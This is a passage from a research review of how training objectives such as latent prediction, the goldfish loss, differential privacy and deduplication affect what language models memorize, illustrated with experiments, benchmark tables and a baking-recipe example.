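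The two versions of BYOL best support the argument about ambiguity. BYOL failed when training hid words, but it did reasonably well when training replaced them with other plausible words, which leaves fewer gaps to resolve. Barlow Twins fits the argument less well, because it worked even with hidden words. Its loss includes a penalty that keeps the embeddings from becoming redundant, so ambiguity may make training fail only when there is no safeguard like this. Dinh and Vo predict that adding LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty to T-JEPA would keep its embeddings spread out but leave it well behind BERT. They have not yet tested this.

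Dinh and Vo don't think the result rules out latent prediction for language, but they say a successful version would have to represent several possible completions instead of one average. Even 3 million sentences is a tiny amount of text by the standards of modern language models. An earlier method, data2vec (2022), predicts representations of masked text without a token loss, and its paper reported language results competitive with BERT-style training. Dinh and Vo mention data2vec as a precursor but did not test it, so T-JEPA's failure may have as much to do with its particular training recipe as with text.

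T-JEPA probably remembers very few details of its training sentences. This doesn't suggest that the training makes models safer, because T-JEPA also failed to learn the general structure.

### Adding latent prediction to the next-token loss

LLM-JEPA avoids this failure by training on both objectives at once. Its loss is

L = Σ −log P(next token) + λ · d(Pred(Enc(Text)), Enc(Code))

The sum is the ordinary next-token loss. Text and Code are two complete views of the same content, such as an English description of a search pattern and the regular expression (a compact code for such patterns) that implements it. Enc gives a view's embedding, which is the model's internal state at the view's last token. The software prevents either view from influencing the other's embedding. The model itself computes Pred, without an extra network. The software adds up to four special tokens after Text, and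 the model's state at the last of them is the prediction. If it adds none, the prediction is Enc(Text). The distance d is zero when the prediction and Enc(Code) point in the same direction, and λ sets the weight of the latent term.

Complete views leave much less ambiguity than a gap in a sentence, because the description mostly determines what the code has to do. Dinh and Vo point out that the next-token loss also keeps the embeddings informative about individual tokens. LLM-JEPA has neither a stop-gradient nor a moving-average encoder, so it relies on this loss to prevent collapse.

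Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to turn English descriptions into regular expressions. The latent term raised accuracy from 51.95% to 71.10% in one comparison, and from 57.29% to 71.46% when averaged over five runs. The gain was much smaller where ordinary fine-tuning already worked well. OLMo-2, a model of similar size, went from 87.09% to 87.52%.

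They also trained the Llama model from random weights on the same small dataset, and accuracy rose from 54.38% to 60.59%. These models didn't reliably learn when to stop, so any output that began with the right expression counted as correct. This is pretraining only in a narrow sense, since the training data contained only descriptions and regular expressions.

The next-token loss followed almost the same curve with and without the latent term, which is the most important result for memory. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model gains structure without becoming a worse text generator. But it also means the model gave the actual tokens about the same probability on average. Verbatim memorization depends on those probabilities, so there is little reason to expect the latent term to reduce it, although the probabilities could have risen for some tokens and fallen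 for others.

They also reduced the weight of the next-token loss, which rewards predicting exact tokens, while holding the latent term fixed. In this set-up, the model got worse at the task as the weight fell. Accuracy was 70.42% with equal weights, 45.80% when the next-token loss had a tenth of its usual weight, and 1.38% at a hundredth. With no next-token loss, the model produced only empty output.

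LLM-JEPA did seem to resist overfitting, which is when further training makes a model worse on new examples. Over six passes through the data, accuracy kept improving with the latent term but began to decline with ordinary fine-tuning. Models that memorize their training examples often show this kind of decline, so LLM-JEPA may memorize less, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether either model could reproduce its training data. The resistance to overfitting may also be fragile. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) repeated this kind of comparison using a method that trains only a limited set of added weights. Accuracy dropped at some point in all five LLM-JEPA runs and in four of the five ordinary ones.

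### Straighter paths and replayed examples

LLM-JEPA needs paired views, which most text doesn't have. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, remove this requirement. A language model's internal state, h, changes with each token it processes. Their method picks three positions in a text, s, r and t, in that order, and adds the penalty

1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

The penalty is zero when the state moves in the same direction from s to r as from r to t. In effect, the model predicts that its state will keep moving in a straight line. The method rests on the hypothesis that error-free text follows a nearly straight path through the space of internal states, which would make sideways movement noise.

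The penalty is usually added to the full next-token loss with a weight of only 0.01 to 0.08. Varying this weight widely barely changed the next-token loss, so here too training still rewards storing details.

In its main result, Semantic Tube Prediction matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with a sixteenth of the data. The researchers made up for the smaller dataset with more passes, so the model saw each remaining example 16 times as often. Repetition is one of the best-established causes of memorization, and the researchers did not measure how much of the smaller dataset the model could recite. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model learned rules instead of examples.

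*Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026), a university course project, applied the same penalty at the boundaries between steps of mathematical reasoning. A version fine-tuned without the next-token loss solved 69.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model had solved 68.8% before fine-tuning, a difference of seven questions out of 1,319, and the version that kept the next-token loss solved 73.0%. Unlike LLM-JEPA's latent term, this penalty did not ruin the model when used alone, but it didn't measurably improve its answers either. The fine-tuning trained only about 4.4 million added weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it probably left most of what the model had learned from next-token pretraining in place.

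ER-JEPA, from Pu and colleagues, rewards detail even more. It stores past training pairs and, at each step, applies both terms of the LLM-JEPA loss to the current examples and to some of the stored ones. With the same amount of computation, it reached 83.65% accuracy on regular expressions, compared with 68.75% for LLM-JEPA. Replaying stored examples gives the model more chances to learn their exact tokens, so any effect on memorization seems more likely to be an increase.

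### Predicting whole sentences

Large Concept Models, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, predict sentences rather than tokens. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, the main model predicts the embedding of the next sentence, and a fixed decoder turns that prediction into words. The main model is trained without a token loss, although the decoder had already been trained with one to write out sentences from their embeddings.

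This design is less abstract than it sounds, because its fixed encoder can't learn to leave out details such as "saddle", as a JEPA's encoder can. Its embeddings also have to contain a lot of detail for the decoder to recover the sentence. If the embedding distinguishes 230 °C from 200 °C, the main model can still lower its loss by memorizing which temperature comes next. The problem of averages also returns because many different sentences could come next, so Meta's researchers also built versions that generate one plausible embedding instead of the average.

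### Evidence about which details survive

Some of these experiments give indirect evidence about memory. In the regular-expression data, some patterns end with a symbol that matches any text, and others end with the same symbol twice. The two endings do the same job, so the choice is arbitrary, like the saddle in the recipe. The single ending is 35 times as common. Huang and colleagues compared accuracy on the two kinds of pattern:

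| Fine-tuning method | Common ending | Rare ending |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 29.9% | 28.0% |
| LLM-JEPA | 68.9% | 32.0% |
| Semantic Tube Prediction | 88.5% | 68.0% |

Accuracy on the rare ending rose with both methods and was slightly higher with LLM-JEPA than with ordinary fine-tuning. It should have fallen if latent prediction made a model drop arbitrary details. LLM-JEPA did improve the common ending far more, which the researchers fairly describe as a bias toward the common form.

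The LLM-JEPA experiments also included something close to a recitation test. Huang and colleagues trained a model on groups of paraphrased image captions, having it predict the embedding of each version from the one before, and then gave it the beginnings of captions from the dataset to complete. In the eight completions they print, the model reproduced two bland captions almost exactly, one about a man riding a horse in a field and one about bowls of fruit on a table. It changed the more unusual ones, turning two hawks on a roof spire into two hawks on a wooden bench, and a bench with "City of London" on it into a vase with a flower in it.

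This is what one would expect from a model that keeps the general structure and invents the details. But the researchers don't show completions from a model trained without the latent term, and any small model might do the same after four passes through the data. Eight examples are also too few to establish a pattern.

In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training two small encoders of the same design on Wikipedia text. One learned only to predict masked tokens, and the other had an additional latent loss. Boukhari tested how well simple classifiers could recover word-level information from each encoder's sentence embeddings. The classifiers were 5.5 to 9.1 percentage points less accurate with the latent loss across five sets of sentences. The encoders scored similarly on tasks that depend on meaning, such as film-review sentiment, where the one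 with the latent loss scored 67.55% and the other 68.69%.

The embeddings therefore seem to have lost some exact wording but little meaning, as the theory predicts. The result doesn't support much more than that, for two reasons. First, the probes tested what an encoder retains of the sentence it is processing, not what its weights retain of the training data. An encoder could represent every sentence vaguely and still have memorized some of them, as VICReg did with photographs. Second, the experiment weighted the latent loss by λ and the token loss by 1 − λ, so adding the latent loss weakened the token loss, which might explain the drop by itself.

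### Closed-book questions

The one matched test of closed-book recall covers only fine-tuning and uses NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues used the question as one view and the answer as the other. Adding the latent term raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 20.12% to 21.59%. Pu and colleagues report a further gain for ER-JEPA.

These results count against the idea that a latent term automatically makes a model forget facts. They don't show whether a model trained with the term from the start would store fewer facts, because the Llama model had already been through ordinary next-token pretraining. Fine-tuning may mostly have made the facts it learned then easier to retrieve.

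Pu and colleagues print five of the questions with each model's answers. One asks for the medical term for the cause of a disease. The ordinary model and ER-JEPA answered "etiology", while LLM-JEPA answered "disease process", which is close in meaning but the wrong term. On another question, LLM-JEPA named the right actor, while the ordinary model named someone else called Gene. All three models dated the start of the Wars of the Roses to 1485, thirty years too late. The models never declined to answer the questions they got wrong.

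In their experiments on regular expressions, LLM-JEPA sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the two embeddings matched almost perfectly, while ER-JEPA got more answers right although its embeddings matched slightly less well. A close match therefore doesn't guarantee that the details are right, which matters to anyone who hopes to use the latent loss to judge what a model knows. Similarly, Yuan found that in mathematical reasoning, the smoothness of the path gave almost no information about whether a step was correct.

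### The missing comparison

No study appears to have pretrained latent-prediction and next-token language models on the same text and then compared them on verbatim extraction, closed-book recall or hazardous-knowledge scores. The experiment would be expensive but not conceptually difficult.

Researchers would train at least three models from scratch with the same size, data and computation. The first would use only the next-token loss, and the second would add a latent term. The third would use only the next-token loss, but at the reduced weight it has in the second model, to avoid the ambiguity in Boukhari's result. A fourth model trained only by latent prediction would also be useful, if someone can find a version that doesn't collapse.

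The training text would include invented procedures for harmless tasks, with made-up quantities that a model could not learn elsewhere. Some procedures would appear once, and others would be repeated many times, either word for word or reworded. Some would also explain what happens if a quantity is wrong, because the traffic-light experiments of Levy and colleagues suggest that latent prediction may keep details with visible consequences.

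The researchers could then test each model for wording, facts and principles, as in the bread example, and add the WMDP questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They would need to compare models of equal general ability as well as equal computation.

A model trained only by latent prediction can't write answers. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers could take the option whose embedding is closest to the predicted one as the model's answer. To test recitation, they would need to add a decoder and train it on text that excludes the invented procedures, because the decoder might otherwise memorize them itself.

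A much smaller first step would be to repeat the experiment in which Huang and colleagues varied the weight of the next-token loss, and measure how many training examples the model can recite at each setting. If recitation falls only as fast as accuracy on new examples, the latent term has no special effect on memory. If recitation falls well before accuracy does, the larger experiment would be worth running.

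## Does penalizing verbatim recall remove facts or only wording?

The latent-prediction methods that work on text keep the next-token loss, so memorizing a passage still lowers it. Researchers can instead change that loss, or the weight updates computed from it, so that training rewards recitation less. They have tested two such methods most thoroughly. The goldfish loss stops a model from reciting long passages but lets it learn most of the facts in them. Differentially private training also makes a model lose facts that appear in very few places, but it greatly reduces accuracy.

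### How the goldfish loss works

For each token in the training text, the goldfish loss follows these steps:

1. Software puts the h tokens before it through a hash function, which turns them into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but the same h tokens always give the same number.
2. If the number is below 1/k, the software hides the token from the loss. This happens to about one token in k.
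3. The model still reads every token, including the hidden ones, as context for later predictions.
4. The loss is the average over the tokens that remain:

L = −(1/N) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 if token i is hidden and 1 otherwise, and N is the number of tokens not hidden.

With the hash, the software hides the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. If it hid different tokens each time, the model would eventually learn the whole passage.

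Suppose k is 4 and a model has memorized everything it can from a 48-token passage. About 12 of the tokens were hidden. If the model has a 0.5 probability of guessing each of them correctly, its probability of reproducing the whole passage is 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. Real probabilities vary a lot from token to token, since a model that knows English can nearly always fill in "the" but would almost never guess "saddle".

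The protection is much weaker for short passages, and a dangerous quantity might be only one or two tokens long. Hans and colleagues extend their example of a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999. If a third of the tokens are hidden (k = 3) and each of those gets 0.95 instead, the chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% to about 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

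### Why a model still learns the facts

A model can learn a fact if at least one statement of it leaves the key tokens visible. If "230" is a single token and k is 4, the software has a one-in-four chance of hiding it in a given recipe. A recipe with different wording has different tokens before "230", so the hash gives a different number and the token again has a three-in-four chance of staying visible. The chance that it is hidden in all of five differently worded recipes is (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024. If k is 50, the token stays visible in a single recipe 98% of the time.

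By the same arithmetic, if a procedure with twelve such quantities appears in one source and k is 4, the model gets no training on about three of them, which might be enough to spoil the procedure. If five sources describe it in their own words, the chance that at least one quantity is hidden in all five is about one in 85. The goldfish loss therefore gives the least protection against procedures that many sources describe, although those are also the easiest to find without a model.

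The choice of h affects whether the method removes facts or wording. When h is small, the same few words often precede a token in unrelated documents, and the method hides the token in all of them. For example, Hans and colleagues say that if h is 7, a model might never learn to complete "Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power". They recommend 13, because two documents that share 13 tokens in a row probably contain text copied from the same source. When h is large, the method hides tokens consistently only within copied passages, so it mostly suppresses wording.

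Models can learn facts without memorizing any sentence that states them, even with the ordinary loss. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about invented events in five styles, including news articles and blog posts, and wrote questions about them. They then trained existing models further on ordinary web text mixed with these documents. The models learned to answer questions about the events, and the conditions that favored this were not always those that favored reciting the documents. Training on structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, even though the lists were shorter and so repeated more often, while training on varied documents worked better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning what the invented events were generally like. But if the result holds for procedures,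 many differently worded accounts of a procedure would both help a model learn the details and get around the goldfish loss.

### Recitation falls and benchmark scores hold

The first experiments, in 2024, used fairly small models. The test in which the goldfish model never recited a passage was deliberately extreme, with 100 training passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. In a more realistic test, Hans and colleagues trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k at 3 or 4, the models' overlap with those passages was mostly in the same range as that of a model that had never seen them.

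Models trained with the two losses showed no consistent difference on standard benchmarks. The most relevant result is from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model trained without the Wikipedia passages did badly on it, and adding them helped the goldfish models as much as the model trained with the ordinary loss. This suggests that the goldfish models learned something useful from text they could not recite. What they learned may not have been facts, since BoolQ supplies a passage with each question and familiarity with Wikipedia's style could also have helped.

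Hiding tokens makes training less efficient. With k = 4, a model has to read 26.7 billion tokens to get a training signal from 20 billion. Its loss on new text is then almost the same as with ordinary training.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 83 billion tokens. Most of the text came from educational web pages and about 2% from old books, including sets of 500 passages that the model saw between 1 and 128 times. They set h to 50 and k to 50, so the loss ignored only 2% of tokens.

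To test recitation, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared its next 500 with the original. Their measure, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models, with recitation measured after 128 exposures.

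| Test | Standard loss | Goldfish loss | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation (Rouge-L) | above 0.95 for most passages | below 0.4 | about 0.18 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.97% | 76.89% | about 25% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 42.24% | 43.00% | about 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.56% | 20.39% | 20% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 24.53% | 26.98% | 25% |

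Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the standard model reproduced the next 8,000 without a mistake for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen 128 times.

The benchmark scores are limited evidence about whether the goldfish loss removes facts. Both models scored close to chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so those tests could not have detected a loss of knowledge. The ARC scores are well above chance, but the small advantage for the goldfish loss is probably noise, since the standard model was ahead on both ARC tests at 3 billion parameters. ARC also tests school science, which appears in many wordings on educational web pages, and the goldfish loss should do the least damage to knowledge of that kind. A better test would use closed-book questions about details that appear only in the repeated books, but Xu and colleagues did not report one.

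### Why hiding 2% of tokens is enough

Setting k to 50 gives short passages little protection. A 48-token passage has about one hidden token, so a model that guesses that token half the time recites the passage half the time. The bread recipe's sentence is about 30 tokens long, and the software has a 55% chance of hiding none of it. A 500-token passage is better protected because it has about ten hidden tokens, and a model with a 50% chance of guessing each one would get all ten right about once in 1,024 tries.

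This explains why exact recitation fails, but not why the overlap falls so far. If the model missed only the ten hidden tokens, Rouge-L would still be 0.98. A score below 0.4 means the model usually diverged from the original after a mistake. Once it writes a wrong word, the text no longer matches the passage it learned, so its next prediction may be wrong too.

Hans and colleagues checked where their models first departed from the original text. With k at 3, the first departure came at a hidden token 77.6% of the time. With k at 128, hidden tokens made up less than 1% of the text but accounted for 40.8% of first departures. A few hidden tokens can therefore cause many of the departures, though at k = 128 most happened at tokens the model had trained on, so imperfect memory was also responsible.

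Recitation is fragile even without the goldfish loss. Xu and colleagues found that standard models recited best when the prompt came from the beginning of a training sequence. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started even slightly later, which is the "positional fragility" of their title. When they placed 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before each repeated passage during training, Rouge-L stayed at about 0.18 even after 128 exposures, as if the model had never seen the passages.

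But the 8-billion-parameter model had learned a great deal about the repeated text. Its perplexity on that text fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, given the correct text up to that point. A model that narrows each token of an old book to three or four options, on average, has clearly stored many of the book's details, even though it can't recite it.

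Hans and colleagues found similar evidence for the goldfish loss when they tried to tell from a model's loss whether it had trained on a particular passage. With k at 4, their best method identified 88.5% of the passages the model had trained on and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those it had not. With standard training, it identified 99.75%. So a model's failure to recite a passage is poor evidence that it has lost the passage's information.

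### Apertus

The largest test of the goldfish loss so far is Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that a Swiss research project released in 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained both models on 15 trillion tokens, again with k and h at 50, and inserted book passages up to 128 times to test recitation (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025).

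Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a passage. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, models trained with the standard loss began to recite substantially after about 64 exposures at 1 billion parameters and 16 at 8 billion. The researchers guessed that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three. The larger Apertus model had an overlap score of 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times and 0.178 on passages it had never seen. Hernández-Cano and colleagues noticed that it often repeated itself when it always chose the most likely next token, which could have artificially lowered the score. When it sampled tokens instead, it mostly stopped repeating itself, and the overlap was still at the level of unrelated text.

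It is unclear how much of this is due to the goldfish loss, because there is no Apertus model trained with the standard loss for comparison. The passages also made up a far smaller share of the training text than in the earlier experiments, where overlap still increased somewhat with more exposures in 8-billion-parameter goldfish models.

The goldfish loss failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages, which had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks or spacing. One extra line break changes the 50 tokens before a word, and therefore the hash, so a word that is hidden in one copy may be visible in another. The model can then learn the whole passage by training on several copies. The goldfish loss would fail in the same way on a dangerous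 document that people had copied and reformatted many times, unless deduplication had removed the extra copies first.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not count high scores on tables, recipe lists and similar text as true memorization, because a model can match much of the wording of such text just by knowing the format. This exclusion is sensible for studying copyright, but in a study of procedures it would leave out some of the most relevant cases, since people often write procedures as lists.

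### Limiting the influence of each training sequence

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect a model. Let D be the training data, and let D′ be the same data with one sequence blanked out. Let S be any set of possible results, such as "the model recites this passage". Training is differentially private if, for every such sequence and every S,

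P(S after training on D) ≤ e^ε · P(S after training on D′) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. S can also be "the model answers 230 °C", so unlike the goldfish loss, this guarantee covers facts as well as wording.

The main example is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4 and δ adds about 0.1 in a billion, an output that has a one-in-a-billion chance when a sequence is left out of training has at most a 7.5-in-a-billion chance when the sequence is included.

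At each training step, software computes a separate weight change for every sequence in a batch. It shrinks any change above a set limit, adds the changes together, and adds random noise before updating the model. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences. If thousands of them push the weights in the same direction, their combined effect is much larger than the noise, but the noise hides the effect of a single unusual sequence. This favors abstraction fairly directly, because the model learns mainly what many sequences have in common.

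According to Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, the model essentially cannot supply information that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply information that appears in many. It should therefore be unable to supply a dangerous quantity found only in a single obscure document, or any equally rare detail about medicine or baking.

The guarantee treats copies of a sequence as separate examples, so it weakens quickly with repetition. Having n copies multiplies ε by n. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and seven copies of a sequence raise the factor from 7.4 to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

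Sinha and colleagues tested recitation on about a million samples of training text. They gave each model 50 tokens from a sample and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens changed. VaultGemma never did, while every earlier Gemma model did at a detectable rate.

Most of those samples probably appeared only once or a few times in the training data. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy. That is only 30% lower, and some of the difference may be due to size, since Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters and larger models usually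 memorize more.

A match doesn't always prove memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen because the text is predictable, so researchers need to compare the passage with similar text from outside the training data. Diwan and colleagues removed repetitive passages but did not make this comparison. Still, at least one of their examples is hard to explain without memorization, because VaultGemma correctly completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which is a long string of effectively random characters.

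### What privacy costs in accuracy

VaultGemma correctly answered 11.24% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. It also did worse on tests that rely less on specific facts. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, VaultGemma's score was 28% of Gemma 3's on TriviaQA, 39% on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), 58% on ARC-Easy and 80% on SocialIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning.

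VaultGemma therefore lost the most on factual recall, as one would expect if private training removes specific details first. But a comparison with GPT-2 1.5B, a non-private model from 2019, suggests the opposite. VaultGemma was better at factual recall, scoring 11.24% to GPT-2's 6.00% on TriviaQA, but worse at some kinds of general understanding, scoring 39.09% to 47.91% on HellaSwag. Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy, because GPT-2 was trained on far less text and VaultGemma may simply be a weaker model overall.

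Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B at least holds the training data fixed. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) had both models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. VaultGemma made more false claims in place of facts it lacked, instead of just leaving those facts out.

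They also measured how often a fact has to appear for a model to learn it under private training. For this, they trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared that often. These numbers don't apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned some facts with a much stricter ε. Its very large batches made the noise smaller relative to what the sequences had in common.

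A private model as capable as today's best might show whether dangerous details disappear while general abilities remain. VaultGemma is too weak to be a good test, and no larger successor appears to have come out. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, still gives VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining and mentions larger models only for fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) also concentrates on fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning can't remove what a model learned in ordinary pretraining.

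### Leakage in other words

A model that can't recite a passage may still be able to paraphrase it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data, but the model still revealed training data in slightly altered form. The filter acted only on the output, so the information remained in the model's weights. The goldfish loss does change the weights, but the model that Hans and colleagues trained with it still kept much of the meaning of passages it couldn't recite.

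Most studies of recitation have counted only exact matches, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Newer measurements suggest that this misses a lot of memorized text. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that outputs nearly matching training text were 96.4% to 99.7% similar to it in meaning. Much of the memorized text was highly structured, such as factual summaries and software metadata. Someone following a procedure could use a near copy as easily as an exact one, unless the copy changed a quantity.

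Diwan and colleagues' results depend heavily on how a match is defined. When they allowed up to 20% of the tokens to differ, VaultGemma's match rate rose from 7.6% to 18.1%, and Gemma 2 2B's from 10.9% to 23.2%. VaultGemma's rate had been 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's, but under the looser definition it was only 22% lower. Some of the extra matches may be due to chance, since predictable text passes a looser test more easily, which makes a comparison with unseen text even more important.

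Kirchenbauer and colleagues' invented events would better test whether specific details survive, because a model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers could train matched models with the standard and goldfish losses, on either one document or five differently worded documents per event, and ask closed-book questions. If the arithmetic above is right, a model trained with k at 4 on single documents would get no direct training on about a quarter of the one-token answers. With five documents, or with k at 50, it should answer almost as many questions correctly as the standard model.

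## How does removing duplicate text change what a model retains?

The goldfish loss failed on Shakespeare and the Bible because the web contains so many slightly different copies of them. Deduplication removes the copies before training, which greatly reduces recitation. Its effect on facts should depend on whether a fact appears in many copies of one page or on many different pages. No study appears to have measured that effect directly, but research on how models learn facts gives a fairly good idea of what to expect.

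### How software finds duplicates

Lee and colleagues developed two methods. The first finds passages that are repeated exactly:

1. Software joins all the documents into one long sequence of tokens.
2. It lists every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana".
3. Repeated passages are now next to each other in the list, as "ana" and "anana" are, so the software only has to compare neighbours.
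4. If two neighbours start with the same 50 or more tokens, the software deletes the passage from one of the two places.

The 50-token limit is cautious. Lee and colleagues inspected repeats of 25 tokens, found no chance matches, and then doubled the length. The bread recipe's sentence about the saddle has only about 30 tokens, so the software would not remove it if many websites quoted it without the rest of the recipe.

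The second method finds whole documents that are nearly the same:

1. Software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words.
2. For two documents, the similarity s is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together.
3. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the software gives each document a numerical fingerprint and looks only at pairs whose fingerprints partly match. The chance that it notices a pair is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99.5% when s is 0.8, 30% when s is 0.7 and 0.04% when s is 0.5.
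4. It counts the edits needed to turn one document into the other. If they come to less than a fifth of the longer document's length, the two are near-duplicates, and the software removes the extra one.

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to four collections. Two of them, C4 and the news collection RealNews, had already been through simpler deduplication.

| Collection | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
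|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

One group of near-duplicates in C4 had 250,933 members. Many near-duplicates were computer-generated pages that filled the same template with different names, dates and numbers. For example, the deduplication software matched two advertisements for flights between different cities, and two Wikipedia articles about different categories of the same award. Removing near-duplicates can therefore delete facts that appear nowhere else. If a website's bread recipes differed only in the loaf, the time and the temperature, the software might keep only one of them.

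### Why recitation falls so far

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on the two deduplicated versions. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, then measured the share of generated tokens that fell within passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.93% for the model trained on the original C4, 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact-passage removal. A second pass raised the shares for the deduplicated versions to 0.26% and 0.17%, perhaps because it repeated every text.

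Removing duplicates didn't reduce the models' general quality. Perplexity on web pages with no near-duplicates was about the same, and on Wikipedia the model trained without repeated passages did better by almost 3 points. The deduplicated models did worse on test pages that had near-copies in the original training data, but those copies gave the original model an unfair advantage. Perplexity averages over all tokens, though, so it could easily stay about the same even if a model lost some rare facts. Lee and colleagues say they did not study possible harms to tasks that need memorization, such as closed-book question answering.

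Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that recitation rises much faster than the number of copies. A passage that appeared ten times in the training data came up about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. They then had two of Lee and colleagues' models write a million texts each. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

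Kandpal and colleagues don't explain the steep rise, but part of the reason may be that reciting a passage requires getting every token right. They mostly counted passages of 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens. If extra copies raise the probability of each token from 0.6 to 0.8, the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of (0.8/0.6)²⁵, or about 1,300, while the probability of each token rises by only a third. A detail such as an oven temperature may be a single token, so the large drop in recitation after deduplication probably overstates how much the model's knowledge of individual details has changed.

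Repetition also strongly predicts memorization in fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tested ways to predict which training examples a model would memorize. In a collection of chatbot conversations with many duplicates, counts of exact and near copies scored 0.96 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures based on the model's loss scored 0.79.

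### Copies of a page and statements of a fact

Suppose a collection of 1,000 pages of equal length includes 100 copies of one baker's rye bread recipe, which gives a temperature of 210 °C. It also includes 100 white bread recipes, each written by a different baker, and all of them recommend 230 °C. The other 800 pages are about something else. Deduplication removes only 99 copies of the rye recipe.

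| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model reads the rye recipe's wording | 100 | 1 |
| Times it reads the rye temperature | 100 | 1 |
| Times it reads each white recipe's wording | 1 | 1 |
| Times it reads the white temperature | 100 | 100 |

Before deduplication, the model had an equal chance to learn the two temperatures. Afterwards, it reads the white temperature a hundred times as often as the rye one. A recitation test would show a large change for rye and almost none for white, because the model read each white recipe only once and so was never likely to recite one.

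Deduplication also gives each remaining page slightly more weight. Each page's share of the loss rises from 1/1,000 to 1/901, an increase of 11%. If the developers train for the same number of steps as before, the model will read each remaining page a little more often. A detail that appeared on only one page before deduplication therefore becomes slightly easier to learn.

### How accuracy depends on the number of documents

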